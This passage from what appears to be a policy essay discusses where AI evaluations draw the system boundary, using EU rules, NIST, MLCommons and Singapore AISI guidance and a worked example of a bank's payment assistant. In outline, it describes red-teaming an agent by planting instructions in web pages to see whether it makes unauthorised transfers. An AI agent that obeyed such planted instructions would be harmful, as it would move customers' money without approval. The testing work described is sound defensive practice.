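The requirements are weaker when the system boundary extends beyond the model itself. Studies of how much a model helps people are listed as a possible method, so they are not compulsory for every risk. Developers must check that their safeguards work, including against people trying to get round them. After release they must monitor the model, including inside any products of their own that run on it. They have no general duty to test every customer's deployment.

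The reporting rules come close to requiring a boundary statement. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office what they assumed about how others would integrate the model, and under what foreseeable conditions their reasons for releasing it would no longer hold. They must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Most of this information goes to the AI Office, so a bank choosing a model may never see it.

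The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but a few misdirected payments at one bank are unlikely to qualify. A developer can therefore comply with the Code even if no one has tested whether its model sends money without approval.

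### Duties of the companies that build and use AI systems

The Act gives other duties to whoever turns a model into a product. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to manage risks throughout each system's life and test it before release. Organisations that deploy such systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the systems and monitor how they work. A bank that builds an assistant on a licensed model and runs it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer of that system.

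These duties depend on how the system is used. A system that judges whether people can repay a loan is on the Act's high-risk list. An assistant that answers questions and makes transfers probably isn't, so the Act would not require the bank to run most of the tests its customers might care about. Banking and consumer law may still make the bank liable for the losses.

### What other bodies count as the thing tested

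The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a wide boundary in its ARIA programme, launched in 2024. ARIA has three levels: testing the model, having people attack the application, and observing ordinary people using it. The levels roughly match the distinction between a chat test and a user trial, and a company can't present one as the other.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses the term "system under test" for what its AILuminate benchmark evaluates. The first version of the benchmark sends single prompts and scores the replies. The score reflects any filter built into a chatbot, but the test doesn't cover tools, long conversations or what users do with an answer. This is response-level evidence in Vishwarupe and colleagues' terms, even though MLCommons uses the word "system". The narrow boundary makes it possible to run the same test on many products.

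Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) sets the boundary around the complete product, which includes the model and the documents, filters, tools, planning and sometimes other agents added to it. It recommends that evaluators access the system as its users do, with the same tools, safeguards and memory of past sessions. They should reproduce tool outputs faithfully but isolate the test so that it can't affect live services.

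The choice of system boundary changes what counts as a failure. A general-purpose model might fail by inventing a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot by inventing a refund policy, and an agent by processing the wrong refund. Singapore AISI suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, then fixing and retesting the system whenever one appears. For other failures, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job, or with similar products.

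### Testing a layer that nobody controls

Suppose a bank's customer uses another company's AI agent to pay bills through the bank. The agent's developer controls the model and the scaffold, the bank controls the payment system, and a vendor controls the fraud classifier. A stranger wrote the web page the agent is reading. Each company can test its own part, but any harm may depend on all of these parts.

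The organisation closest to the harm is usually best placed to lead the test. The bank can't read the vendor's rules, but it can send payments through the classifier and see which ones get through. It could also offer agent developers a copy of its payment system with dummy accounts, so that each developer could run its agent from start to finish without either side sharing its code. Nobody controls the web pages, but testers can write their own and plant instructions in them.

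This depends on cooperation, which contracts can secure in advance. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with most of their suppliers on the information and technical access the providers need. A bank outside that category can ask for the same terms, but a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get them from a large model developer.

An independent evaluator can help when competitors won't share information. Under the Code, model developers generally have to bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or they have looked for evaluators early and found none. After release, developers must also give enough independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These rights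 cover only the model, so an outsider who wants to include the bank's payment system needs the bank's permission.

If a harm crosses many companies, probably only a public body can bring them together. For example, a financial regulator could run an exercise with several banks and agent developers to find out whether one planted instruction can trigger transfers at all the banks. Singapore's and Korea's institutes have already tested agents jointly, so this kind of work can be shared, at least between governments.

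### The case against requiring wide boundaries

Cost is one good reason not to require every developer to test the whole system. A tester can run a set of prompts overnight, but a system test may need custom connections, specialists in the field and, in sensitive industries, equipment on the company's own premises. A requirement that is a minor inconvenience for a large bank could keep a small company out of the market. For this reason, the Code allows smaller developers to report in less detail.

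Wide tests also take time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of its model evaluations. If a full test with customers takes three months and the supplier updates the model every six weeks, every result describes a system the bank no longer runs. The bank may also put off a change that would make the assistant safer because it would have to restart the test.

The results are also harder to reproduce. Even two map-reduce scaffolds had very different effects on DeepSeek's score in Gringras's study, and adding a payment system and a group of customers creates many more such differences. An outsider who gets a different result can't easily tell whether the first test was wrong or the bank has changed something since. Singapore AISI lists comparing results across deployments as an unsolved problem.

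Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that only narrow tests allow large-scale comparisons between laboratories. They reply that the field often puts comparability ahead of validity, and propose testing models in a few fixed, shared scaffolds. These would be more realistic than a bare prompt and easier to compare than real products, but they would help only partly because no customer would be using exactly those scaffolds.

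Finally, a wide test that counts only completed transfers can hide how many the assistant attempts. That number matters to any other company that uses the same model without the bank's safeguards.

The best compromise is probably to require two kinds of evidence and report them separately, as the GHG Protocol's draft does with required and optional emissions. All developers would run a fixed, narrow test so that others could compare their models. Anyone who makes a claim about a deployed product would also have to test at the system boundary the claim implies. A company that doesn't want to pay for this wider test could make a narrower claim. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, regulators would have reason to require the wider test whatever the company claims.

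### A boundary statement

Readers can judge a result much better if the evaluator says what was inside the boundary. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a template with six entries: the level of the claim, evidence about the model, evidence about interaction with users, the scaffold and whether it varied, the deployment context, and the configurations that the evidence supports. Evaluators can write "not measured" for the evidence about interaction.

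Life cycle assessment (LCA) practice suggests adding a functional unit and a list of exclusions, with reasons, to the boundary statement. Gillenwater complains that LCA results often combine old data with predictions and that people apply them at scales nobody studied, so the statement should also give a date and a range of use. It would be more useful if it also gave the likely direction of each error and listed the events that require a new test.

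The bank could fill it in as follows, using the invented figures from its nested tests. Suppose the bank has also shown customers 50 fraudulent transfers that passed the payment system's checks, and the customers failed to cancel 10 of them.

| Entry | The bank's assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | Deployment level: fraudsters using the assistant will cause fewer than 100 unauthorised transfers a year |
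| Functional unit | One year of use, with 30,000 to 100,000 fraudulent requests |
| Configuration | The model version, instructions and tools in use on 1 December 2026, with payment checks on and an hour for customers to cancel |
| Layers included | Model, scaffold, transfer tool, payment system, customers' response to alerts |
| Model alone | Agrees to 0.05% of fraudulent requests in chat |
| With tools | Attempts 10% of the transfers (8–12%) |
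| With safeguards | The payment system misses 5% of attempts (3–8%) |
| With customers | 20% of the transfers that get through go uncancelled (11–32%) |
| Result | About 50 unauthorised transfers a year, with a 90% interval of 19 to 130 |
| Not measured | Whether the assistant helps customers check its advice |

The interval assumes, as before, that the errors in the separate estimates are unrelated. The exclusions need a table of their own, because each one has a different reason and a different effect:

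| Left out | Reason | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New methods that fraudsters adopt after release | Nobody has seen them yet | Too low |
| Customers who are busy or distracted | People in the trial knew they were being tested | Probably too low |
| Phone calls from the bank's fraud team | The trial ran without staff | Too high |
| The rules inside the vendor's fraud classifier | The vendor refused access, so the bank tested only its decisions | Unclear |
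| A faulty update that affects all customers at once | The bank tested one version | Too low for the worst day |
| Losses from bad financial advice | Outside the claim | None, but the claim offers no reassurance about them |

A reader can't add these errors up, because the bank hasn't measured their sizes. But more of the errors in the table understate the risk than overstate it, so 50 is probably somewhat optimistic.

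The statement also lets readers apply their own standard. The best estimate is below the limit of 100, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Under Srivastava's rule, the bank could not yet say that the evidence supports its claim. A less strict reader might accept the roughly 11 percent chance of exceeding the limit. The bank could also begin with half of its customers. If the number of fraud attempts also halved, the upper end would fall to about 65, although fraudsters might concentrate on the customers who have the assistant.

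Some events should cancel the statement until the bank has tested again:

- The supplier changes the model, or the bank changes its instructions or tools.
- The bank or its vendor changes the payment checks, the alerts or the time for cancelling.
- Staff find a method of fraud that the tests didn't include.
- Fraudulent requests exceed 100,000 a year.
- Customers report more than 25 unauthorised transfers in three months.

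The bank doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation after every change. A new alert calls for another customer trial, while a new model calls for new tool tests and a check on whether its transfers still look the same to the payment system.

The last trigger needs a threshold that rarely causes a false alarm. If the true rate is 50 transfers a year, the bank should expect about 12 or 13 in three months, and more than 25 would be very unlikely. If the true rate is 130, it would see more than 25 in about nine quarters out of ten. This assumes that the transfers happen independently and that customers report them all. If they report only half, the bank should set the trigger lower.

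A dishonest company could still write "not measured" in every awkward row. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their template won't prevent this, but argue that a reviewer can easily spot a claim about deployment that has no evidence from deployment. That works only if someone reviews the statement. The bank could make the review easier by giving an outside auditor the claim, the boundary and the exclusions before testing begins, much as Gringras registered hypotheses in advance. The auditor could then check whether the bank had removed a layer from the statement after seeing its results.
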